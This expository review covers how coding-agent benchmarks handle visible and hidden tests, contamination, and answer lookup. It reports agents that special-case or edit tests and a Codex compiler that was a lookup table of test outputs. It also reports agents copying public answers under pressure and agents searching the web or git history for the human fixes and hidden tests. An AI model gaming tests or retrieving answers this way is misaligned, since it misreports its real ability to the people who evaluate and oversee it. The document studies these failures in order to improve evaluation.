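The averages combine two versions with very different results. Sonnet 5.5 passed 43% of the one-off tasks, while none of the Claude models passed a conflicting one. In the other study, agents cheated on 21% of the one-off tasks and 4% of the conflicting ones. An agent can pass one wrong test by adding a single special case, but this doesn't work when two tests contradict each other.

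Read-only access would have prevented at most 16 of these 95 passes. The number would probably be lower, since an agent that can't change a test may special-case it instead. Bobadilla and colleagues also note that the test file was broken in four of the tasks, so changing it may have been a repair. Locking the tests would have made no difference for the Claude models.

Agents could also often cheat without running the tests. Ghosh examined 55 passes, including nine from runs in which the prompt announced a review. In 16 of the 55, the agent put the special case into its first version of the code, before running any tests. Letting agents read tests but not run them would therefore still allow much of this cheating.

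Instructions still helped. Sonnet 5.5 passed 22 of 60 one-off tasks with the ordinary prompt and only 1 of the same 60 after Ghosh added a sentence telling it not to special-case tests. It did as well as before on the original tasks.

Neither study hid or locked the tests, so the evidence on the effect of test access still comes from 2025 models. The newer cheating rates are hard to compare with the older ones because the prompts and tools differed. Neither study used SWE-bench tasks, on which the 2025 models cheated most.

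### Why scores fall when the tests are hidden

Agents in *ImpossibleBench* solved fewer of the original tasks when they couldn't see the tests. Hiding the tests removes feedback on the agent's work and part of the specification, as well as the opportunity to cheat, so the drop shouldn't be attributed entirely to prevented cheating.

Tests often contain requirements that the issue leaves out, such as the exact warning text in the scikit-learn task. An agent that can read the test will copy the text, but one that can't will probably fail even if its fix is good. This part of the drop in scores when tests are hidden comes from rejecting good fixes.

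Hiding the tests makes the work itself worse because the agent loses feedback. An agent that sees a test fail can look for the mistake and correct it. Without the test, it may submit the same mistake unless it writes its own test that catches the problem. Whether this is unfair depends on what the benchmark is meant to represent. Developers who fix a reported bug usually start without a test for it and have to work out how to check their fix.

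Evaluators hide tests to remove the opportunity to cheat. Agents also cheat on tasks that can be solved honestly. Zhong and colleagues read some transcripts that the monitor had flagged, in which agents had passed the original tasks with visible tests. Most of these agents had cheated by changing tests or special-casing them, so some of the score with visible tests was unearned.

Hiding the tests changes all three variables in the formula for the measured score, (1 − *a*)*p* + *b*(1 − *p*). It raises the false-rejection rate *a* because the agent no longer sees requirements that are stated only in the tests. It lowers the true success rate *p* because the agent gets less feedback, and the false-acceptance rate *b* because the agent can't fit its code to the tests.

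An invented example shows how the effects add up when a harness reveals previously hidden tests. Suppose an agent correctly solves 60% of its tasks when the tests are hidden, and the tests reject 20% of its correct solutions and accept 5% of its wrong ones.

| Change after the tests become visible | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None yet (tests hidden) | 0.80 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4 | 0.500 |
| False rejections fall from 20% to 5% | 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4 | 0.590 |
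| True success rises from 60% to 70% | 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.3 | 0.680 |
| False acceptances rise from 5% to 30% | 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.30 × 0.3 | 0.755 |

The score rises by 25.5 points, from 50% to 75.5%, but the agent correctly solves only 10% more of its tasks. Another 9 points come from solutions that are no longer unfairly rejected, and 7.5 come from cheating. Someone who saw only the two scores couldn't tell how much each of these contributed.

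In *ImpossibleBench*, scores on the original tasks recovered when agents could read the tests but not change them, so cheating by changing tests can't explain much of the drop when tests were hidden. But read-only access restores the specification, the feedback and the chance to special-case the tests all at once, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed to the recovery.

### When agents get the real tests

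In test-driven development, programmers write tests first and then write code until the tests pass. In *TDFlow*, Han, Maddikayala and colleagues (2025) built a system that splits this work between people, who write the tests, and language models, which write the code. They gave the system the human-written tests that SWE-bench normally hides.

TDFlow divides the work among several agents. One reads the code and the failing tests and proposes a patch. The system runs the tests, and a debugging agent steps through the code for each test that fails and reports what went wrong. The first agent then uses the reports to write a new patch, and the process repeats for up to ten rounds. If no human-written tests are available, another agent first writes them from the issue description.

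| Tests available to TDFlow on SWE-bench Verified | Tasks resolved |
|---|---|
| Human-written tests | 94.3% |
| Human-written tests, but no debugging agent | 87.2% |
| Tests TDFlow wrote itself | 68.0% |

The paper's introduction gives TDFlow's result with its own tests as 69.8% instead of 68.0%. Han and colleagues also couldn't run 45 of the 500 tasks. The 94.3% figure matches 429 of the remaining 455, but 68.0% matches 340 of 500 and no whole number out of 455, so the two results probably cover different sets of tasks. Even if TDFlow had failed all 45 missing tasks, it would have resolved 85.8% with the human-written tests, almost 18 points more than with its own.

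TDFlow could run tests and learn from failures in both cases, so the gap depends mainly on what the tests contained. The human-written tests were the same checks it had to pass, including any for requirements missing from the issue. Its own tests were sometimes wrong, which made their feedback misleading. Removing the debugging agent while keeping the same tests lowered the score by about 7 points, which gives some idea of how much better feedback adds.

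TDFlow resolved 93.3% of the tasks where all the tests it wrote were valid, meaning that they failed on the original code and passed with the gold patch. Han and colleagues conclude that the main remaining obstacle is writing good tests. But agents probably write valid tests most easily for clear and simple issues, which they might have solved anyway, so better tests might not bring the same success on the other tasks.

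Cheating seems to explain little of TDFlow's result. Three programmers inspected all 800 runs with human-written tests, 500 on SWE-bench Verified and 300 on the smaller SWE-bench Lite. They found seven cases of cheating, which Han and colleagues counted as failures. This low number is consistent with the high rates in *ImpossibleBench*, because TDFlow's tasks could be solved without cheating, its prompts discouraged cheating, and its patches couldn't touch test folders. The inspectors may also have missed code that fits the tests in subtler ways. Researchers can look for such code with a further set of hidden tests, as the benchmark SpecBench does.

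Seeing the tests doesn't make the tasks easy for every system. Han and colleagues also gave the human-written tests for SWE-bench Lite to four existing systems, all running on GPT-4.1.

| System | Tasks resolved with the tests visible |
|---|---|
| OpenHands | 47.8% |
| ExpeRepair | 48.6% |
| SWE-agent | 49.0% |
| Agentless | 61.0% |
| TDFlow | 88.8% |

The four older systems failed on 39% to 52% of the tasks even though they had information about what the tests required. Agentless did best, perhaps because it could write up to 40 patches per task and have them all checked against the tests. It could succeed without diagnosing why a patch failed, as long as one of the 40 passed. The comparison is rough because Han and colleagues excluded runs that broke down, so the percentages for OpenHands and TDFlow cover only 201 and 278 of the 300 tasks, respectively. They also didn't report results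 for the four systems with the same model and hidden tests, so the table doesn't show how much access to the tests helped.

### Telling the three losses apart

A better experiment would restore one thing at a time. Some agents would get only the issue, as on SWE-bench, and others would also get a written list of everything the tests require. The list would restore the specification without revealing any test inputs. SWE-Bench Pro reports a related comparison, with and without the extra requirements in its task descriptions.

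The harness could restore feedback while keeping the tests hidden by running them whenever the agent asks and reporting only whether its code passed. This would be a stricter version of Marmoset's release tests. The harness would have to limit requests, since an agent with unlimited attempts could work out some of the answers by trial and error.

A last group of agents would get read-only tests. The harness would grade every group on the usual tests and on extra tests that no agent had seen. If the agents with read-only tests did better on the usual tests but not on the extra ones, they probably fitted their code to the tests they could read. If they did better on both, the tests helped them write better code.

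Without such an experiment, the drop in score after hiding the tests gives only an upper limit on the points gained by cheating, assuming that visible tests never make honest work worse. If an agent scores 75.5% with visible tests and 50% with hidden ones, cheating may account for up to 25.5 points, though in the invented example it accounted for 7.5.

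## How much overfitting do held-back tests reveal?

Code overfits its visible tests when it passes them but fails on other inputs that the task covers. Researchers can measure this with the visible-hidden gap, which is the pass rate on visible tests minus the pass rate on hidden tests. A program containing only hard-coded answers to the visible tests would have a gap of nearly 100 points, while a correct program would have no gap, provided both sets of tests are sound. Most programs fall in between, and for these the gap alone doesn't show whether the agent cheated or wrote an incomplete program.

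### Visible features and hidden combinations

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) measured the gap for agents that build whole programs from scratch. They count 30 tasks, but their full list has 31. The smallest task is a reader for the JSON data format, with a reference program of about 1,500 lines. The largest is the kernel, or core, of an operating system, with a reference program of about 110,000 lines. For each task, the agent gets a written specification, skeleton code and a set of visible tests that it can run while it works.

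Each visible test checks one feature, and the hidden tests combine those features. In a database task, for example, separate visible tests check joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups, while a hidden test may require all three in one query. The specification given to the agent states that people will use the features together. Tasks have 59 visible and 93 hidden tests on average, and the reference programs pass all of them, so a perfect score is possible.

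The researchers made about 2,000 runs with three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, and OpenCode, an open-source tool that they ran with several other models. In most settings the visible scores were close to perfect, but the hidden scores were much lower. The gap between the two was roughly 43 to 48 points for Claude Code. Weaker models had larger gaps than stronger ones, although their visible scores hardly differed.

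The gap also grew with the size of the reference program. Zhao and colleagues report an increase of 28 points for every tenfold increase in code size in their abstract, and about 27 in the body. The abstract doesn't mention that this is the increase in the 90th percentile, the gap that only a tenth of runs exceed. The average gap grew too, but they give no rate for it in the text. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines.

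Code size is a poor predictor of the gap in any single run, since it accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Zhao and colleagues suspect that gaps widen because the number of possible interactions between features grows much faster than the number of visible tests. That is plausible, but a JSON reader and an operating system differ in more than length, so other differences could also contribute to the trend. Some of the test sets are also small. One database task has only 11 hidden tests, so each is worth about nine percentage points.

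### The lookup-table compiler

In one task, Codex had to write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can run. Instead, it ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and stored what each one printed in a 2,900-line table. The program it wrote computed a fingerprint of the incoming C code, looked up the fingerprint in the table and produced code that printed the stored output. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

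Codex was working under AIDE, one of the study's three search methods. A search method determines which of the agent's earlier programs to develop further. AIDE keeps the versions in a tree and builds on the one with the best visible score. Linear revises a single program repeatedly and returns the last version, while Autoresearch does the same but keeps the version with the best visible score.

Earlier in the same run, AIDE had produced a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. AIDE discarded it because the lookup table scored higher on the visible tests.

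All four researchers work at Weco AI, and three of them (Srikanth, Wu and Jiang) co-wrote *AIDE* (2025), the paper that introduced the method. They therefore had an interest in how AIDE performed, but their results for it were mixed. With AIDE, Codex got its best hidden score but OpenCode had its largest gap, and no method was best for every agent. Longer searches didn't reliably close the gap.

Choosing the program with the highest visible score can create a gap between visible and hidden scores even if the agent never fits its code to the tests. Suppose an agent writes 20 programs that would each pass 80% of all possible tests, and the visible set has 15 independent tests. Each program has a 0.8¹⁵, or 0.035, probability of passing all 15, so the chance that at least one of the 20 does is about 51%. If one does, the agent would choose a program with a visible score of 100% and an expected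 hidden score of 80%.

### Honest programs with large gaps

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but their own inspection of the programs doesn't support this. Deliberate exploits like the lookup table were rare. More often, an agent had written separate code for each feature and the pieces didn't work together. One database program passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones, because its grouping code couldn't find columns that came from a joined table. The researchers say this failure wasn't deliberate.

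SpecBench was also run on a 186,000-line compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision, with the help of the GCC torture suite, a collection of over 900 test programs. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Overfitting to the visible tests can't explain this gap, because neither Claude nor its supervisors had ever used SpecBench.

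Almost all of the compiler's failures involved invalid programs that it should have rejected, such as one that passes three arguments to a function that takes two. The hidden set has 61 tests of this kind and the torture suite has none, so nobody had noticed the problem. Zhao and colleagues conclude that human-guided development can also lead to reward hacking, but a simpler explanation is that this requirement was untested.

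The size of this gap depends heavily on which hidden tests are chosen. Of the 299 hidden tests, 150 came from the torture suite, and the compiler passes all of them. Without those tests, it would have passed about 99 of 149, or 66%, and its gap would have been about 31 points.

In a further experiment, Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible set. If agents had neglected combinations only because no visible test required them, this should have closed the gap between visible and held-back scores. On one database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9. On the C compiler it grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely changed, probably because the agents couldn't get the combinations to work. A smaller gap isn't always an improvement, since harder visible tests can shrink it by lowering the visible score.

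An earlier study by the same team, included as an appendix, shows how broadly the label "reward hacking" can be applied. Agents had to speed up 43 small programs for graphics processors. The visible score was the speed of the small program alone, and the hidden score was the speed of training a whole AI model that used it. In 73.8% of cases only the visible score improved, and the researchers counted all of these as reward hacking. But if a small program takes up 1% of the training time, even a genuine improvement to it will hardly speed up the training.

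One remedy is to compare the agents' gap with that of a good solution, which corrects for hidden cases that are harder for everyone. *OWE-Bench* (2026) does this for a task about designing concrete buildings. Averaged over six models, the agents' gap exceeded that of the best-known designs by 0.107 on the benchmark's reward scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.019 to 0.187. About half of the excess was related to building size, which counts for more in the hidden set. The same comparison wouldn't change SpecBench's results, because its reference programs pass every test and so have no gap.

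Large gaps without obvious cheating also occur in *AgentSWE* (2026), in which coding agents build other agents to a written requirement. Eleven runs ended with a score of at least 90 on the visible cases but averaged 9.9 on the hidden ones. Only one of the eleven is reported to have hard-coded its answers, and it had just two visible cases. On the benchmark's optimization tasks, however, the researchers found fitting to the visible cases in 14 of 25 runs.

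### Reading the code to find out why it failed

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Countdown-Code* that a gap between visible and hidden test results is not enough to infer cheating, because ordinary mistakes can also make a program pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones. For each programming problem, they showed a model up to three tests and hid the rest. A second language model, GPT-5-nano, then read each solution along with both sets of tests. It flagged solutions that copied values from the visible tests or returned fixed answers that wouldn't work on other inputs.

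Khalifa and colleagues compared these labels with human ones using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was between 0.60 and 0.81, so the labels are useful but far from certain. The researchers calculated the cheating rate only among solutions that passed the visible tests, because otherwise a model that failed every test would appear never to cheat. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, the rate ranged from 3% for an ordinary model to 41% for one that had learned to cheat during training.

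*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026), a benchmark first released in November 2025, directly compared hidden tests with language-model judges. It used 154 hard contest problems from LiveCodeBench and held back a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten per problem. The agents could read and edit the remaining tests and the script that ran them, but were not told that other tests existed. The agents were Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

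Across the three agents, 14 solutions passed all the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test. Human reviewers read all 14. Nine of the 154 problems were ambiguous, meaning that their tests rejected some valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. The table counts the solutions to these problems separately.

| Reviewers' verdict | 145 unambiguous problems | 9 ambiguous problems |
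|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 2 | 5 |
| Heuristic that doesn't solve the problem in general | 3 | 0 |
| Honest but slow, or missing a special case | 4 | 0 |

On the unambiguous problems, only two of the nine solutions with a gap involved reward hacking. All five such solutions on the ambiguous problems did, but some of those problems were almost impossible to pass without hard-coding the expected answers.

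Hidden tests also missed some faulty solutions. Three more of Claude's heuristics passed every visible and hidden test. A heuristic here is a shortcut that works on many inputs, such as solving small cases properly and always returning 0 for large ones. Other solutions contained hard-coded answers but failed even the visible tests, so a search limited to solutions that pass the visible tests would have missed them.

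The language-model judges read the problem statement and the final code. On the unambiguous problems, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no known errors, and GPT-5 raised one false alarm. Gabor and colleagues conclude that hidden tests add very little to a good judge. However, they had only 12 confirmed cases, and people checked only a sample of the solutions that no method had flagged, so the figures probably leave out any cheat that all the methods missed.

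Judges may also do worse on larger codebases. In *ImpossibleBench*, they missed at least a third of the cheats on SWE-bench tasks. Hidden tests are cheaper to run than a judge, and an agent can't mislead them with instructions written into its code. Gabor and colleagues suggest using them as a first filter for outright cheats, since no hard-coded solution to an unambiguous problem passed all the hidden tests.

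### How many hidden tests are enough?

If a faulty program passes each hidden test with probability *q*, and the results are independent, it passes all *n* tests with probability *q*ⁿ. With *q* = 0.8, it passes all of 10 tests about one time in nine, and all of 30 tests about one time in 800.

| Chance of passing one test | Passes all 10 | Passes all 30 | Tests needed to catch 99% of such programs |
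|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.107 | 0.001 | 21 |
| 0.95 | 0.599 | 0.215 | 90 |
| 0.99 | 0.904 | 0.740 | 459 |

EvilGenie held back at most ten tests per problem. Ten tests will usually catch a program that is wrong on a fifth of inputs, but not one that is wrong on a hundredth.

Real tests catch less than the table suggests because their results are correlated. If 30 tests consist of ten groups of three near-copies, a program will pass or fail each group as a whole. The 30 tests then catch no more than ten would, and a faulty program with *q* = 0.8 passes them all with probability 0.107 instead of 0.001.

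Correlation also arises when tests share a blind spot. Suppose half of all faulty programs pass each test with probability 0.6, and the other half have a fault that none of the tests can reach. The average chance of passing a single test is still 0.8. But the chance of passing all ten tests is 0.5 × 0.6¹⁰ + 0.5 × 1, or 0.503, and for 30 tests it is 0.500. The extra 20 tests catch almost no more faulty programs, because nearly all those that pass the first ten have the unreachable fault.

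EvilGenie's hidden tests were a random sample from the same pool as the visible ones, so both sets probably missed most of the same errors. This would explain how Claude's heuristics passed both. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) describes a program for checking web addresses that passed every visible test but failed hidden ones with long chains of subdomains or unusual encodings. In one of the study's set-ups, five of the 55 programs failed the hidden tests. All 55 had passed the visible tests, so the model never revised them, and more rounds of feedback from those tests wouldn't have helped.

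Hidden tests that differ in kind from the visible ones, like SpecBench's combinations, are more likely to reach such faults. But they make the gap harder to interpret, because it then includes both what the agent couldn't do and what it fitted to the visible tests. With a random split like EvilGenie's, a large gap is stronger evidence of fitting, but a small gap is weak evidence that the program works.

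Adding tests also makes honest programs more likely to fail at least one. A nearly correct program that passes each test with probability 0.98 will fail at least one of 10 independent tests 18% of the time, and at least one of 30 tests 45% of the time. So anyone who treats a single hidden failure as a sign of cheating will accuse more honest agents as the test set grows. The number of failures is more informative. Each of the four honest solutions in EvilGenie failed only one hidden test, while the lookup-table compiler failed all 299.

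### Public scores under user pressure

*Chasing the Public Score* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2026) looked for cheating in the code itself and also recorded visible and hidden scores. Its benchmark, AgentPressureBench, has 34 machine-learning tasks, such as predicting house prices or identifying dog breeds. The agent writes code that learns from training data and then makes predictions for two other sets of examples, one public and one private. The correct answers for the public set are in the agent's folder, but those for the private set are hidden, so the public score plays the role of the visible tests.

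Each run lasted up to 30 rounds. After each round, a simulated user told the agent its public score and demanded a better one. Thirteen models made three runs on each task, for a total of 1,326 runs. GPT-5 mini screened every round for use of the public answers, and GPT-5.4 reviewed the rounds it flagged. On a sample, GPT-5.4 agreed with the majority of human reviewers 92% of the time, and most of its errors were cases it missed.

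The reviews found cheating on every task and in 403 runs (30%) overall. Chen and colleagues give a total of 462 in their conclusion, but 403 fits their other figures better. Cheating rates of 61.0% for the four GPT models and 27.3% for the five Claude models amount to about 388 runs, leaving 15 of the 403 for the DeepSeek and Llama models, which rarely cheated. In about half of the rounds with cheating, the agent copied the public answers into its predictions, and in almost half it trained on them.

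The gap between public and private scores was a poor measure of this cheating. In a task that involved locating characters in old Japanese documents, Claude Opus 4.6 turned the public answers into predictions and scored 1.00 on the public set and 0.00 on the private one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also used the public answers directly in a task that involved writing out Russian text as it is spoken, and scored 1.00 and 0.97. When the prompt forbade this, it scored 0.97 on both. Cheating produced a gap of only 0.03 because honest methods already worked so well on this task.

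Stronger models cheated more often. After five rounds, the correlation between a model's rank on the private sets and its cheating rate was 0.77. But in SpecBench, stronger models had smaller gaps. The tasks are very different, but the results are compatible if SpecBench's gaps come mostly from incomplete programs, which stronger models write less often.

Chen and colleagues studied the effect of pressure by varying the user's tone in a smaller experiment with four models and three tasks, which gave 12 runs per tone. Private performance is the average rank on the private sets, from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

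| User's tone | Runs with cheating by round 5 | Average round of first cheating | Private performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 3 of 12 | 19.67 | 0.92 |
| Demanding | 7 of 12 | 8.17 | 0.44 |
| Very demanding (the default) | 9 of 12 | 4.08 | 0.33 |
| Abusive | 5 of 12 | 12.17 | 0.31 |

Pressure made agents cheat earlier and didn't improve their private results. Agents that reached a perfect public score early often stopped there, which left them little time to find a better method. Agents did less early cheating with the abusive user than with the very demanding one, but with 12 runs per tone, the difference may be due to chance.

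Instructions made a larger difference. With the default prompt, agents cheated in all 12 runs. When the prompt explicitly forbade using the public answers for training or prediction, they cheated in one. A milder reminder to treat the answers as test data, not training data, only reduced the number to nine. In one of those nine, Opus 4.6 reread the reminder and decided not to train on the answers, but copied them into its predictions.

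## Do hidden tests stay hidden?

Keeping tests out of the agent's container doesn't guarantee that they stay secret. With a public benchmark like SWE-bench, a model may have memorized the tests or fixes during training, or an agent may look them up while it works. Developers can also learn about the tests indirectly by scoring many versions of an agent and keeping the best. An agent can pass all the tests without seeing them if it copies the human fix.

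### What models remember from training

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a search for contamination in GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each task, GPT-5 received the task's ID, description, gold patch and tests, and had 15 turns to draw out what the tested model had memorized. It could change the instructions, rephrase its questions and write the opening words of the reply. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task the reply contained, from "none" to "strong". Because GPT-5 had the answers, its questions could have leaked them, so a second judge checked the strong cases for leaks, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

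Gemini, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 could each reproduce the human fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. When GPT-5 gave Gemini only a task ID, Gemini wrote out a change to Django's rule for valid usernames, including the line numbers. GPT-5.2 reproduced another Django fix from a short hint. Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment that an astropy fix had removed. This is weaker evidence because the comment was in astropy's public code before the fix, so Opus could have known it without seeing the fix.

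OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks produced strong evidence, so its probe shows that contamination exists but not how common it is. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) give rates for a similar test in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. People revealed each issue to a model piece by piece and checked its replies for details they hadn't yet given. Every model tested recalled something specific on more than 65% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, though this includes cases where it only named the right file or function. Each model recalled part of the actual fix or its tests on more than 18% of the tasks.

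### Why vague tasks reward memory

OpenAI first became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its researchers had considered almost impossible. The hidden tests for one of them, a Django task, use a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. But GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1 or 4.2, that the code it was working on might be older, and that hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

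GPT-5.2 seems to have known the parameter from Django's release notes. A model that has learned to use recent versions of Django will probably know it too, so developers can't prevent this kind of contamination just by keeping SWE-bench out of the training data.

Memory saves a capable agent some work on a clearly described task, but it can matter more on an underspecified one, where it can supply a requirement that the agent has no other way of knowing. Suppose two agents can each fix 80% of the bugs in a benchmark, and a fifth of the tasks have tests that require a name the task description doesn't give. An agent with no memory of the project fails all of those tasks and scores 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. An agent that remembers half of the names scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%, although it is no better at fixing bugs.

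The problem gets worse as agents improve, because once they solve nearly all the clear tasks, most of the remaining points are in tasks with hidden requirements, where memory helps most. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, so 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points. The best score had risen by 6.0 points in the six months before OpenAI's report. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the 31 tasks GPT-5.2 solved from memory, and earlier models may have solved some of them too, but memory could plausibly account for a good part of such a small gain.

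### Disguising the code

Chen and colleagues disguised the code in SWE-bench Verified, without changing what it does, to measure how much agents' familiarity with the code adds to their scores. Their software renamed files, functions and classes, so Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. It also reworded the issue, reordered the code within files, and rewrote the code near the bug in a different style. The software then translated the agent's changes back and graded them with the usual tests.

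| Model | Original code | Disguised code | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 |

Gemini's drop isn't comparable with the others, because Gemini was tested only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. For the other three models, the new names caused most of the drop, lowering scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points on their own. Rewording the issue lowered one model's score by 2 points and didn't change the other two scores.

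The disguise may lower scores simply by making the code harder to understand. To check, the researchers ran GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks newer than the model, and it solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. But if the disguise had cut the score by the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified, the model would have solved only four or five fewer tasks, a difference that is hard to distinguish from chance.

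The drops of 6 to 14 points come from losing the benefit of both remembered answers and ordinary experience with the project. Using that experience is legitimate, just as a developer who has worked with Django for years finds the right file faster than a newcomer. In one Django task, the agent needed 37 actions with the familiar names and 217 with the new ones, and submitted the same patch both times.

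### Looking up the fix during the run

An agent that doesn't remember a fix may still be able to find it. In 2026, Cursor, a company that sells a coding tool and trains its own models for it, audited 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that another agent read the record of each run, without knowing whether the run had passed, and judged whether Opus had worked out the fix or retrieved it. Opus had retrieved the fix in 63% of the successful runs. In 57% of all runs it found the merged pull request or the corrected file on the web, and in 9% it found the fix in the project's version history.

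Cursor then removed the history, blocked most network access and ran the benchmark again. Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point.

These figures imply that Opus 4.8 could have solved most of the tasks whose fixes it copied. Copied fixes accounted for 63% of its 87.1% score, or about 55 points, but the score fell by only 14 points. If the restrictions affected no other tasks, Opus still solved about three quarters of the ones with copied fixes. Researchers at Reflection AI and Scale AI, the creator of SWE-Bench Pro, found something similar (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026, *SWE-Bench Pro V2*). One model had copied the human fix word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks, and it still solved 237 of them after the researchers blocked GitHub. The other 114 were worth 15.6 points on the 731-task benchmark.

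Cursor has a commercial interest in the subject, since it promotes its own benchmark built from private code, but it also published the unfavorable result that its own model had the largest drop on SWE-Bench Pro. It matters more that Jain doesn't report how often the auditing agent was wrong, and that closing the network can also hamper honest work, for example by blocking documentation. The task images that Cursor used were also out of date, as SWE-bench's maintainers had already started removing later history from theirs. Jain also reports that agents tried to look up answers more often when the prompt told them to keep working without stopping.

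In a few runs, agents got hold of the hidden tests. One found a web page with a copy of the benchmark's tests and gold patch. Another obtained the test files and hard-coded the error message they expected. In a third case, an agent couldn't reproduce a bug in the data tool jq because its container had a newer version installed. It concluded that someone had already fixed the bug and went looking for the fix.

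Other organisations found the same behaviour in 2026:

- Poolside, which trains coding models, saw one of them gain 20% on SWE-Bench Pro over a weekend of training. As Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* recounts, other benchmarks showed no such jump, which made the team suspicious, and they soon found an exploit. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) states that all four of the agent benchmarks it uses were open to lookup, through leaked history or web search.
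- On July 28, Scale announced a change to a benchmark in which agents write tests. Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* explains that models such as Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 had started looking up the projects' own fixes. When the local history didn't contain them, the agents searched online and sometimes in the source files of installed packages.
- Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its index of coding agents in mid-June because some models had copied solutions from the project history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

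After Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with the DeepSWE benchmark in its index, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which scored 73. That fits Cursor's finding that GPT models generally gained less from lookup. But the two benchmarks contain different tasks, and many of SWE-Bench Pro's tests were faulty, so lookup may explain only part of the change.

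### What repeated scores give away

Suppose a benchmark has 100 yes-or-no questions with secret answers, and someone submits 20 sheets of random guesses. About nine sheets will get more than half of the answers right, averaging about 54. The guesser then fills in a new sheet with the majority answer from those nine on each question. Each of the nine is slightly more likely to be right than wrong on any question, and the vote combines these small advantages, so the new sheet gets about 60 right. On 100 new questions, a majority vote of nine sheets of random guesses would get about 50 right.

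This is adaptive overfitting. Each new submission depends on earlier scores, so submissions gradually adapt to the particular questions in the set. Developers of coding agents do something similar, though not by random guessing, when they try 20 prompts on a benchmark and combine the changes that raised the score. They can do this in good faith, without reading a test.

Blum and Hardt studied the voting attack in *The Ladder* (2015), which concerns competitions like those on Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the best predictions from data. With *k* submissions and *n* secret answers, the attack can inflate the score by an amount proportional to √(*k*/*n*), so a hundred times as many submissions inflate it about ten times as much.

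Their remedy, the Ladder, announces a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin. Otherwise, it repeats the old one. It also rounds the scores it announces to a multiple of the margin. With a margin of 5, five submissions might look like this:

| Submission | Ordinary leaderboard | Ladder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 50 |
| 2 | 47 | 50 |
| 3 | 54 | 50 |
| 4 | 57 | 55 |
| 5 | 51 | 55 |

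On the ordinary leaderboard, the guesser learns that submissions 1, 3, 4 and 5 were better than chance and can use them in the vote. The Ladder shows an improvement only for submission 4. The next submission would have to score more than 60 to reveal anything further, and a random sheet scores that high less than 2% of the time.

Blum and Hardt prove that the Ladder's error is at most proportional to (log *k*/*n*)^(1/3). Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions raises this limit by only about 26%. In their simulation of the attack with 4,000 secret answers, the ordinary leaderboard became badly misleading, while the Ladder's error stayed within the range expected by chance.

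The Ladder has weaknesses too. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an attack that exploits the best score the Ladder releases, and proposes releasing a randomly varied estimate instead. A participant with many accounts can also collect feedback through each one. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of secret examples needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts.

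### The reusable holdout

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) presents a different approach. In machine learning, a holdout is a set of examples that researchers keep back to check a model trained on other examples. An algorithm called Thresholdout compares the model's results on the two sets. If the results are close, it reports only that they are close. If they differ, the model has overfitted the training examples, and Thresholdout returns the holdout result with random noise added. Researchers can run a huge number of these checks on the same holdout as long as they don't overfit too often, because learning that two results are close reveals very little about the holdout.

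A harness with visible and hidden tests could copy this by telling the agent only whether its pass rates on the two sets were close. The agent would learn that its code had a general problem, but not which hidden test it failed.

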